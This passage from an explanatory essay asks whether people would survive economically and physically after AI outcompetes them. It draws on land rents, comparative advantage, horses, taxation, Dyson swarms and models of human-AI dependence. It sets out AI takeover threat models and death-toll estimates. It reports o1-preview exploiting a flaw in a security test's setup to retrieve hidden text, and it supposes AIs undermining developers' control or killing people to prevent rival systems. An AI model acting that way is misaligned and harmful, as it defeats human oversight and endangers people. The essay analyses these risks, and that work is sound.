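Forecasts for the next few years mostly leave land out too. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with only labour and one kind of capital. In its most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore almost the same as without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99), but wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower and wages in other jobs are 34%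 higher. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, even as it lowers labour's share. So people could have several good years before any shortage of land began to matter.

### Comparative advantage

Many people answer these worries with comparative advantage, the result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they rely on it too heavily. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works through an example with two imaginary countries.

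| Hours of work to make | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 18 + 8 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 30 + 20 = 50. If they trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania can make 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and both countries have what they wanted. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

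This works because the countries give up different amounts to make a hotdog. In the time it takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Trading at any price between those two, such as 2 buns per hotdog, leaves both better off.

In the theory, each side is better off trading than living alone. Sylvania never has to work more than 50 hours, because it can always stop trading and make its own buns. A worker without land has no such fallback. If a machine can make ten hotdogs for a cent, nobody will pay the worker more than a cent for ten, which take ten hours to make at Sylvania's speed. The worker still gains by trading, but as Korinek says in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, the theory doesn't predict that the terms of trade will be good enough to live on.

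The theory also doesn't compare trade with theft. Freedonia gains one hour by trading. If seizing Sylvania's bakeries took one hour of work and saved three, Freedonia would gain two. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land. He applies the same reasoning to the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

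### What happened to working horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Over the same period, the human population grew by more than three-quarters and the economy grew several times over, so there was plenty of work to do, and horses must still have had a comparative advantage in some of it.

Farm horses disappeared because they cost more to keep than their work was worth. Suppose a horse costs $10 a day to feed and stable, and a tractor can do the same work for $3. Nobody will pay more than $3 for the horse's work, so its owner loses at least $7 a day by keeping it. The owner can use comparative advantage only to find the job on which the horse loses the least money. Farmers bred fewer replacements and sold many of their horses for slaughter.

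Horses lost most of their food supply because of tractors, even though tractors don't eat oats and so, in ecological terms, barely competed with them for food. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules. Once the animals were no longer worth their feed, farmers turned most of that land over to other uses.

Horses never owned their pasture, though, and they couldn't vote. A horse with a legal right to the rent from a few hectares could have lived on that income after tractors replaced it. The US horse population has also partly recovered, to between six and seven million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing horses. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses hasn't approached zero.

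People might keep some work for a similar reason. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, where customers may want a human. Restrepo expects that some work the economy can grow without, such as hospitality and live performance, may never be worth automating. Such work could provide a good living as long as the customers have money. But most of them would probably be other people, and a village that has to buy food from outside can't support itself if its inhabitants only perform for each other.

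Jobs that machines can't do would give people a stronger position. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds to Restrepo's model an essential physical task that only people can perform. Labour then keeps a fixed share of output forever, say 30%, so wages grow as fast as the economy. The result depends on a particular equation and on nobody ever building a robot that can do the task.

### Trading with ants

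In "We Don't Trade With Ants", the AI researcher Katja Grace disputes some writers' claim that machines wouldn't bother to trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, she argues, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, guarding crops against other insects or finding leaks in walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost perhaps $3 if they accepted sugar. For $5 a day, she estimates, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a person could. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them or agree on a price. Machines and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading.

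It would also be worth it for people to pay ants just to leave the house. In a market, people could likewise charge machines for getting out of their way by selling or renting them land.

Her argument shows that a huge gap in ability doesn't rule out trade, but whether trade would keep people alive depends on what they cost. Ants look like a bargain because $3 a day feeds a million of them, but only about one person. Epoch AI expects machines eventually to do more work than people with the same amount of energy, since machines don't tire or lose concentration. In that case, people would be like the horses rather than the ants. Grace accepts that machines will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, but notes that they might become very powerful well before then. Trade could matter a great deal in the meantime.

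### Whether owners and voters could keep their share

Moravec proposed that people tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds. In 1999 he wrote that this would probably give people "some breathing room", perhaps for a long time.

In the land example, the tax would be affordable. Growing grain for 8.2 billion people takes about 490 million hectares, or a third of the world's cropland. A tax of a little over a third of the rent on cropland would therefore pay for everyone's grain, whether the machines bid $8,760 a hectare or $87,600. A tax on rent also does little economic damage, because landowners can't respond by producing less land. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) concludes that as long as governments can tax such rents, replacing workers with machines could leave everyone better off.

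In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests two ways to protect people directly. One is a guaranteed income large enough to live on. The other is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights. If those rights included farmland they couldn't sell, a reservation would work like Restrepo's zone without AI, except that people wouldn't have to bid against machines for the land.

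Machines might have their own reasons to respect property. If there were many of them, they would need some way to settle who owned what, and a machine that seized human land might lead others to expect the same treatment. But a legal system can protect its members and exclude everyone else, as when European settlers enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Native Americans.

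People could also lose their property legally. Korinek notes that machines might accumulate resources within the existing rules by being more productive or more patient than people. If machines' wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than people's, the ratio of human to machine wealth would halve about every 35 years and fall to about a thousandth of its starting value in 350. The widening gap alone wouldn't starve anyone who kept 0.07 hectares of farmland. But some owners would sell, and their grandchildren would have to live on whatever money was left.

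The main doubt about taxes is whether governments would keep collecting them for people's benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies have had to hire people and please them as customers. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which, according to the paper, is a large part of why they built schools and extended political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens much less. The companies could also use their wealth to influence voters and laws, which would make the taxes harder to keep.

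They distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Entertainment and other goods that take little besides computing may still be very cheap. Suppliers might also stop making things that only people need. In Korinek's model, machines can produce entirely for other machines, which contradicts some people's assumption that companies' need for human customers will always prevent this.

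Norway is some evidence against the idea that a state neglects its people once it has another source of money. It has earned enormous sums from oil and gas since the 1970s, put much of the money into a public fund, and remained a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in what pays for them. But Norway still depends on its citizens to do most of its work and to defend it, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs them for anything.

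*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to pass taxes on rent or put farmland into protected ownership. Both would probably be easier while governments still depended on human workers, because those workers could go on strike.

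## Whether machines would leave people the small share they need

Taxes and property rights protect people only while someone enforces them. Suppose nobody could, and machines were able to take everything in the solar system. People might still survive if the machines left them the share they need, which is tiny on an astronomical scale.

### The price of sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance *d*, its light covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area πR², so the share of the Sun's light that it intercepts is:

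πR² / 4πd² = R² / (4d²) = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky uses this figure in the MIRI essay on sunlight. He imagines machines surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. If they left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, they would lose less than a billionth of the energy they could collect.

People could live on much less than that. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on about 800 gigawatts in total, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But bodies need food, and growing it takes more energy. At the earlier figure of 10 kilowatts per person for food grown under lamps, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, which is four times all the energy people now use but only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

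A real gap could let out more sunlight than the formula suggests, because from the Earth the Sun looks like a disc half a degree wide, not a point. For light from the whole disc to reach the Earth, a gap in a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across, or roughly one part in 70,000 of the shell. Most of the light passing through would miss the Earth, and the machines could catch it with more collectors farther out. The gap would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit. So 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the smallest share of the Sun's output that machines could give up while leaving the Earth's sunlight alone, and with a careless design they would give up much more.

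### Why a low price may not help

Yudkowsky argues that machines wouldn't necessarily leave people the share they need just because it is small. His example is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People couldn't get the money by selling him a biscuit for $77 either, because he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere.

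Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to repair Notre-Dame cathedral after the fire of 2019, so he does spend heavily on some things he cares about. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because wealth makes it easy for Arnault to pay for what he wants but doesn't determine what he wants. An AI indifferent to people would likewise have no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources to keep them alive.

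Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes a similar argument about the Earth itself in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that machines wouldn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because they could harvest both. However large the Sun is, an indifferent AI would still harvest a forest if it contained more energy than it took to collect. Even if the machines left the forest alone, it would freeze once they had surrounded the Sun.

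Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That is about thirty years of human energy use, so it might be valuable to machines that had only just taken over. But the Sun releases as much in about 50 microseconds. Machines that already used the Sun's full output would gain almost nothing by burning the biosphere, so even a very weak reason to keep it would be enough to stop them.

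### Whether machines would ever have enough

Yudkowsky and Soares both assume that machines would keep seeking more resources. The usual argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007) listed four drives that self-improving systems would have: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He developed the idea in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Resource acquisition is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A machine that plays chess and one that looks for cancer drugs have different final goals, but more computers could help both. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that more matter and energy could help with almost any goal by providing extra hardware, backups and protection.

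In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro predicts that such systems will try to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count. He also describes a "resource balance principle", according to which a system should divide its resources so that a little more would be equally useful to each of its parts. If U is how well the system expects to do by its own goals, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts each part receives, then:

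∂U/∂x₁ = ∂U/∂x₂ = …

The same reasoning makes Yudkowsky's point exact. If spending on human survival adds nothing to U, while spending on anything else adds something, the system maximizes U by spending nothing on human survival, however rich it is.

Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of reasoning can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that we sometimes need to know an agent's goals to tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that matters here. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the leading defences of the idea, including mathematical theorems, don't show that AI would seek power to the point of disempowering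 humanity.

Some wants can be fully satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of oxygen. A diver with a broken air supply will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile it. They argue that an AI with many goals still wouldn't be safe, because a single goal that could never be fully satisfied would give it a use for unlimited resources. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep using energy to check the car's colour and defend it against anyone who might paint it blue.

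But the last of these wants would be very weak. An AI that was already 99.9999999% sure the car was red could gain at most a billionth of what a red car was worth to it. If it cared about people even slightly, that concern could easily outweigh the gain. A goal of this kind is therefore dangerous only in an AI that is almost completely indifferent to people.

Yudkowsky also argues that the existence of some easily satisfied AIs would not stop companies from building more ambitious ones. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Competition between companies would favour systems that try harder, as *Can we just make it lazy?* also argues. Even a lazy AI might not stay harmless, because according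 to *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, it might find that the easiest way to finish a job is to build a harder-working AI.

As evidence that companies already train AI to be persistent, Yudkowsky describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. This is good evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show that the model's goals were unlimited. A chess program may try to keep every pawn, but it still stops at checkmate. Nothing in the account suggests that o1-preview pursued anything more once it had the text.

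*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended goals might be easy to satisfy. For instance, an AI might want a high score on each task, and developers could give it one as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. Suppose the AI would give up a guaranteed score only for a gamble with at least a 99% chance of success. If it was 95% sure the developers would keep their promise to give it the score, it would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success was above about 94% (0.99 × 0.95).

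The post describes two attempts to find out what Claude Opus 4.6 wanted by offering it payments. In one, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences of its own, which may be true or may be what it was trained to say.

In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly proposed that developers train AIs to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain income to a gamble on getting the whole solar system. But risk aversion would not restrain machines that were certain they could take everything. The post on satisfying preferences concedes that AIs vastly more powerful than people would still pose a high risk of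 taking control. It also warns that if a tenth of an AI's motivation were ambitious, that tenth would control its behavior once the rest was satisfied.

### How little concern would be enough

Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that this leaves out the most important question. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment, honouring gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well.

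*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* reprints a longer exchange on this question between Christiano and Soares, from the comments under another of Soares's posts. Christiano estimates that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Evolution produced this kindness without deliberately trying to, whereas developers train AI to imitate people and to be kind to them, or at least to appear so. He thinks one could reasonably put the chance that AI will be slightly kind at 50% or somewhat lower, but not near zero.

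Humans are only one example, and Christiano admits that one counterargument is quite good. Evolution shaped people's kindness before they were smart enough to reason their way around it, but developers keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness made a system worse at its tasks, enough training would eventually remove it.

Soares mainly replies that an AI's concern for people would have to take the right form. He accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But an AI might grant everyone's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. It might also prefer an altered version of humanity, much as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds stranger possibilities,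 such as an AI that counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Soares hasn't tried to estimate precisely how confident he is that this kind of concern would fail to save people, and he isn't sure his confidence would be above 90%.

In several of these examples, people survive, though often badly or in a form they wouldn't have chosen. Soares therefore argues more convincingly that slight concern wouldn't let people flourish than that it wouldn't keep them alive. But some of his examples end in death, and nobody knows how common such outcomes would be.

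Christiano also suggests that an AI with no concern for people might spare them if other civilisations wanted it to. It might cooperate with those civilisations, even without any contact, because it expected agents that reason in similar ways to cooperate in return. Soares finds this reasoning confused. He thinks it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't count that as leaving people alive.

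### The cost of waiting

Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. Machines that built factories as fast as they could might wreck the climate, partly through waste heat, long before they surrounded the Sun. The main drawback of sparing people would then be the delay from building more carefully, which he guesses is closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025).

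Machines that waited would lose some resources because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The region that a spacecraft leaving now could ever reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt thinks even preserving the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and copying their minds into computers would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. Machines that cared only very slightly about people might choose one of these lesser options.

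Whether slight concern is enough also depends on how one measures it. A commenter on Greenblatt's article imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. That sounds like a lot of concern, but the AI would wait only about twenty minutes to save everyone if it could eventually reach 10 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. It would then lose two galaxies, or 200 billion stars, for each year it waited.

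An AI that found each extra galaxy less useful than the last might wait much longer. People value extra money less as they get richer, which is partly why they can be generous with small fractions of it. Christiano's argument works if an AI would set aside a small share of everything for weaker creatures. It can fail if the AI puts a fixed value on each person and values every additional star as much as the last. It can also fail if the AI is impatient, since a month's delay might then matter far more to it than losing a few distant galaxies.

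### War between machines

Christiano considers a war between AI systems the most likely way people might die after machines took over. This is because one side in a war would lose far more from a delay than machines as a whole would. Suppose two equal rivals each double their industry every month. If both wait a month to protect people, each still ends up with half of everything. If only one waits, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of everything instead of one part in 60 billion, so slight concern for people would no longer be enough to make it wait.

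The rivals could solve this problem by agreeing to wait, and each would lose almost nothing by doing so. But they would have to trust each other to keep the agreement, or be able to check that the others were keeping it. A weaker AI might also kill large numbers of people while taking power, for example by carrying out threats to make the rest give in.

Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong for the others to resist. Several commenters disagree. One finds rival groups plausible but still expects them to cooperate in disempowering people, and points out that European colonial powers fought each other constantly while taking over other people's land.

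Having many AI systems might also help people. If even one of them cared about human survival and owned a billionth of the available resources, it might be able to pay the others to leave the Earth alone, provided the machines respected one another's property. This possibility is a hopeful counterpart to Yudkowsky's point that one greedy system is enough to use up the sunlight.

### People as builders of a rival

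Even an AI that wanted nothing people use might have a reason to kill them. Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone did not. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this, especially if they tried to evade surveillance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument about an AI that wanted only a few solar systems, because a rival might want those systems too.

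An AI that lived among the asteroids and took nothing from the Earth could still worry about what people might build on Earth. It might worry more if people still had their laboratories and power stations than if it had already taken most of what they needed.

A commenter replies that several superintelligent guards for each person, along with the machinery to support them, would use far less than a trillionth of the available resources. This is plausible for machines that control the Sun. If the guards used 10 kilowatts per person, the total would again be 80 terawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. But an AI that had only recently taken over the Earth would have about 20 terawatts of human energy production, so it would need a method that used less power.

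An advanced AI could, for example, shut down the factories that make advanced chips. Only a handful of companies can make these chips, and their factories are large and easy to find. People without chips could still farm, and they would be very unlikely to build a superintelligence. Soares gives a low probability to a future in which people survive but can never advance beyond a low level of technology. The commenter thinks machines could avoid imposing even that restriction without giving up much.

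The danger from people would also shrink as the AI grew. A superintelligence is better than people at building superintelligences, so other machines, including its own successors, would soon threaten it more than people did. The motive to kill people would be strongest early on, when the AI was least able to guard them and a rival had the best chance of catching up. Whether people survived that period would depend partly on how quickly it passed.

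### Estimates of the death toll

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). *Resources for Chapter 5*, a supplement to the book, gives two central reasons. People are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

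Greenblatt finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die if AI took over. Some commenters on Soares's post agree, although they think a takeover would be terrible in any case. Their rough estimates are all conditional on a takeover by an AI with goals its makers didn't intend.

| Estimate by | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of people die | about 50% |
| Another commenter, at first | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
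| The same commenter, at first | Everyone dies | about 33% |
| The same commenter, later | More than half of people die | 40% |
| The same commenter, later | More than 99% of people die | 20% |
| Greenblatt | Everyone dies | about 25% |

Christiano adds that claiming death is certain rather than 50% likely barely strengthens the case against letting AI take over, and makes the people who claim it look unreasonable. Soares answers that his post was meant to show what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent, not that everyone will probably die. The claim that AI probably wouldn't care about people needs a separate argument, which he says he has made elsewhere.

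Greenblatt also puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at about 15%. He adds about 5% for the takeover itself and 4% for machines that actively want people dead or altered beyond recognition. Overall, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

The largest of these figures depends mostly on a guess about whether AI would have even a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of that at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive would be enough to protect people from industrial expansion at about 80%. Together these give a 68% chance of protection. The commenter who imagined an AI scoring stars and lives puts the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% and keeping the 80% lowers the chance of protection to 12%.

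Experiments on current AI systems can't easily settle which guess is better, since a system may treat people well only because they can still retrain it or switch it off.

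## Whether machines would keep depending on people

If machines couldn't survive without people, they would have a reason to keep people alive even if they cared nothing for them. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch *Press* of 13 June 1863, Butler thought machines would also treat people kindly. The machines' existence, he wrote, would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals", and "physicians" would attend to those that broke down. He expected people to live with machines much as horses and dogs live with people, and to be better off for it.

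Nine years later, Butler was more guarded. In his satirical novel *Erewhon*, he gave the same argument to people whom a character considers dangerously complacent. In this version, the machines depend on people only "in a great measure" and would "rule us with a rod of iron".

The example of domestic animals only partly supports Butler's conjecture. The world has more than a billion sheep because people want wool and meat, but American farmers gave up most of their horses once tractors could do the work. So his conjecture depends on how long machines would go on needing people. It also assumes that machines would treat people kindly if they needed them, which may not follow, since people slaughter many of the sheep they raise.

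### Repair as a reward for helping

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, tests Butler's idea with a model of natural selection. An AI lineage consists of many copies that share software and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses all its resources to make more copies or diverts a fraction *c* to a service for people, such as public health. Lo and Zhao call a copy that helps people "aligned" and one that doesn't "self-directed". They use these terms only to describe what the copies do and assume nothing about the copies' goals.

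Helping people isn't enough to make helpfulness spread among AI systems. If one lineage of AI systems makes humanity richer, and people then build more data centres, rival lineages that did nothing to help can use them too. The helpful lineage falls behind because it used resources on helping that its rivals kept for themselves.

A disaster can preserve AI systems' tendency to help people. Because copies of a system share software and infrastructure, one fault or power failure can disable all of them together, and people then decide which to repair. If people prefer to repair the copies that helped them, helping works as a hedge. It puts the lineage at a slight disadvantage in ordinary cycles but saves part of it when such a failure occurs.

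Suppose a failure happens with probability *p* in each cycle. Let *f* be the fraction of copies that help and *s* the accuracy with which people direct their repairs, so that a helpful copy gets repaired with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. A repaired copy leaves h_H copies in the next cycle. The lineage's own ability to recover adds h_A for every copy, repaired or not. In a normal cycle, an unhelpful copy leaves *m* copies and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c). The lineage's long-run growth rate is then:

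p log(h_A + h_H[fs + (1 − f)(1 − s)]) + (1 − p) log(m[1 − cf])

The first logarithm covers failures and the second covers normal cycles. Selection favours the lineages with the highest growth rate, and the fraction of helpful copies that achieves it is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h_A/h_H) / (2s − 1)

The best fraction is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The term p/c is the value of the hedge, which is larger when failures are common or helping takes few resources. Everything after the minus sign reduces that value. The reason to help is weaker when repairs reach unhelpful copies by mistake or when the lineage can recover by itself.

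In one example, Lo and Zhao use a failure rate of 2% per cycle and assume that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% in each normal cycle. If repairs are perfectly accurate and the lineage can't recover alone, the best fraction of copies that help is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Over 100 cycles with two failures, a lineage in which every copy helps ends up about 170 times smaller than one in which a fifth do, because all its copies grow 10% less in each of the 98 normal cycles. A lineage in which no copy helps disappears at the first failure. The table shows how the best fraction falls when people make mistakes or the lineage can partly repair itself.

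| Accuracy of human repairs | No recovery without people | Recovers 5% as well as with people's repairs | 10% as well | 20% as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | under 1% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | none |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | none | none |
| 85% | none | none | none | none |

If people's accuracy is below about 85.5%, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even in a lineage that can't recover without them. Once a lineage can recover by itself about 20% as well as people's repairs would allow, selection favours no helpfulness even if people never make a mistake. Selection could therefore stop favouring helpfulness long before machines stopped needing people.

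People can do better by also rewarding help in ordinary times. If they give helpful copies enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full helpfulness even without a disaster. If people identify helpful copies with 90% accuracy and helping takes 10% of what a copy normally earns, the reward would have to be 12.5% of normal earnings, because some rewards go to the wrong copies. Customers who pay for AI services already provide something like this, but they pay for what is useful to them, and a system can be very useful to its owner while harming everyone else.

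The hedge also requires copies of the same system to behave differently from one another, which is strange to expect of identical software. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite case, where all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example above, with perfectly accurate repairs, it favours complete helpfulness only while the lineage's own ability to recover is below about 0.6% of what people provide, a much lower threshold than 20%.

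### How dependence wears away

A lineage can stop depending on people by spending resources on self-repair instead of on helping. In the model, this switch is abrupt. The best lineage spends nothing on self-repair while a unit of resources provides more protection through people's goodwill, and it stops helping altogether once self-repair provides more. People who monitored only the machines' helpfulness would therefore have no warning of the switch.

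Growth alone can have the same effect. Suppose people can restore a million copies after each failure, and a lineage can restore 1% of its copies by itself. With a million copies, people can restore 100 times as many as the lineage can, and the best fraction of helpful copies is about 19%. With ten million, each copy gets a tenth as much human help on average, and the best fraction falls to about 10%. It reaches zero at a little over 20 million, although the machines are no better at repairing themselves than before. Lo and Zhao prove that this loss becomes permanent if the machines can keep growing without human help. In this example, growth of just under 10% in each normal cycle would be enough.

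This dilution matters most for repairs that people have to make one machine at a time, such as replacing burnt-out hardware. It matters less for software, because a patch can restore a billion copies as easily as a million.

People may also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking is expensive, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it. In the model, careful checking is a trait that people inherit, and it dies out when its benefits are entirely shared. The public-goods problem is real, but inheritance is an odd way to represent it, since governments can pay for inspections out of taxes, as they do for food and aircraft.

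### Some help, but too little

Selection might favour some helpfulness, but too little to keep people from dying out. In the model, helpful copies raise the growth rate of the human population and self-directed copies lower it, and both effects get stronger as machines become more numerous relative to people. If a unit of helpful activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and machines' influence can grow without limit, more than half of the activity has to be helpful for people to survive. The best fraction in the example was never above 20%, which would be enough only if a unit of self-directed activity did less than a quarter as much harm as a unit of helpful activity did good. If the fraction is too low and machines can outgrow people without human help, the human population falls to zero.

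The outcome is different if machines depend on people completely, so that they can't recover from any failure without them. When the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, so the next few failures shrink the machine population and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the number of people never falls permanently towards zero, even if the machines are too unhelpful for people to thrive. This is the paper's best support for Butler, and it doesn't require the machines to be kind. The proof assumes that even a very small human population could recover, which an Allee effect might prevent.

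Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the machines could partly repair themselves, and a larger human population could provide better repairs. The human population started out with too little help but was still growing. In 52% of the runs, its growth made repairs valuable enough to push helpfulness above the required level within ten human generations. One of these runs had five failures in the first human generation, which slowed the machines down, while a run that people lost from the same starting conditions had only one.

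These percentages depend on invented numbers. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges and found enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% of normal earnings for helpful copies raised this to 36%, and choosing favourable ranges for everything else raised it to 99.7%. Nobody has the failure records needed to estimate *p*, so none of these figures is a probability that people will survive.

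The model also leaves out how the harm would happen, because it represents all of AI's good and bad effects on people with two constants. It assumes that lineages adapt at once, but in three simulated cases the machines took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to the fraction that selection favoured. Machines that started out helpful could therefore stay mostly helpful for centuries after selection stopped favouring helpfulness. But this delay applies only to blind selection among existing types. A system that understood its situation, or a company that wanted to cut costs, could drop the helpful behaviour in a single update.

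### What dependence buys

A machine that needs people doesn't have to treat them well. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the relationship as a bargain over resources. Suppose AI produces a certain amount with people's cooperation and a fraction θ of that amount without it. An AI that doesn't care about people would give up at most a fraction 1 − θ of the resources to keep them cooperating. If people need a share *x* to be as well off as they were before AI, exchange can protect them only while:

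1 − θ > x

Technology could make *x* quite small. If AI made the land and energy people use ten times as productive, people would need only a tenth of the resources they had before. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people would do better to leave them that tenth, but one that would lose only 5% would do better to keep it. The AI's overall capability makes no difference, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them.

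Threatening damage could also give people leverage. In Mohseni's model, the fraction of its output that an AI would lose in a conflict is added to 1 − θ. An AI that would lose 5% without people's cooperation and another 7% to sabotage might still concede a tenth. But the damage people can do will probably become a smaller fraction of AI's output as that output grows, and the AI would be better off without people if damage were their only leverage.

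A large 1 − θ makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee it. A party with most of the bargaining power gives the other side only enough to keep it working. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the people they enslaved for most of their income, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive and under control, but not to free them or treat them well. Dependence is therefore a stronger reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to live well, which is roughly what Butler's rod of iron suggests.

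Who supplies what AI needs also matters. If several groups can each supply it, they undercut each other, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. A single group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the factories that make advanced chips, could demand much more. But the benefits would go to that group, and everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

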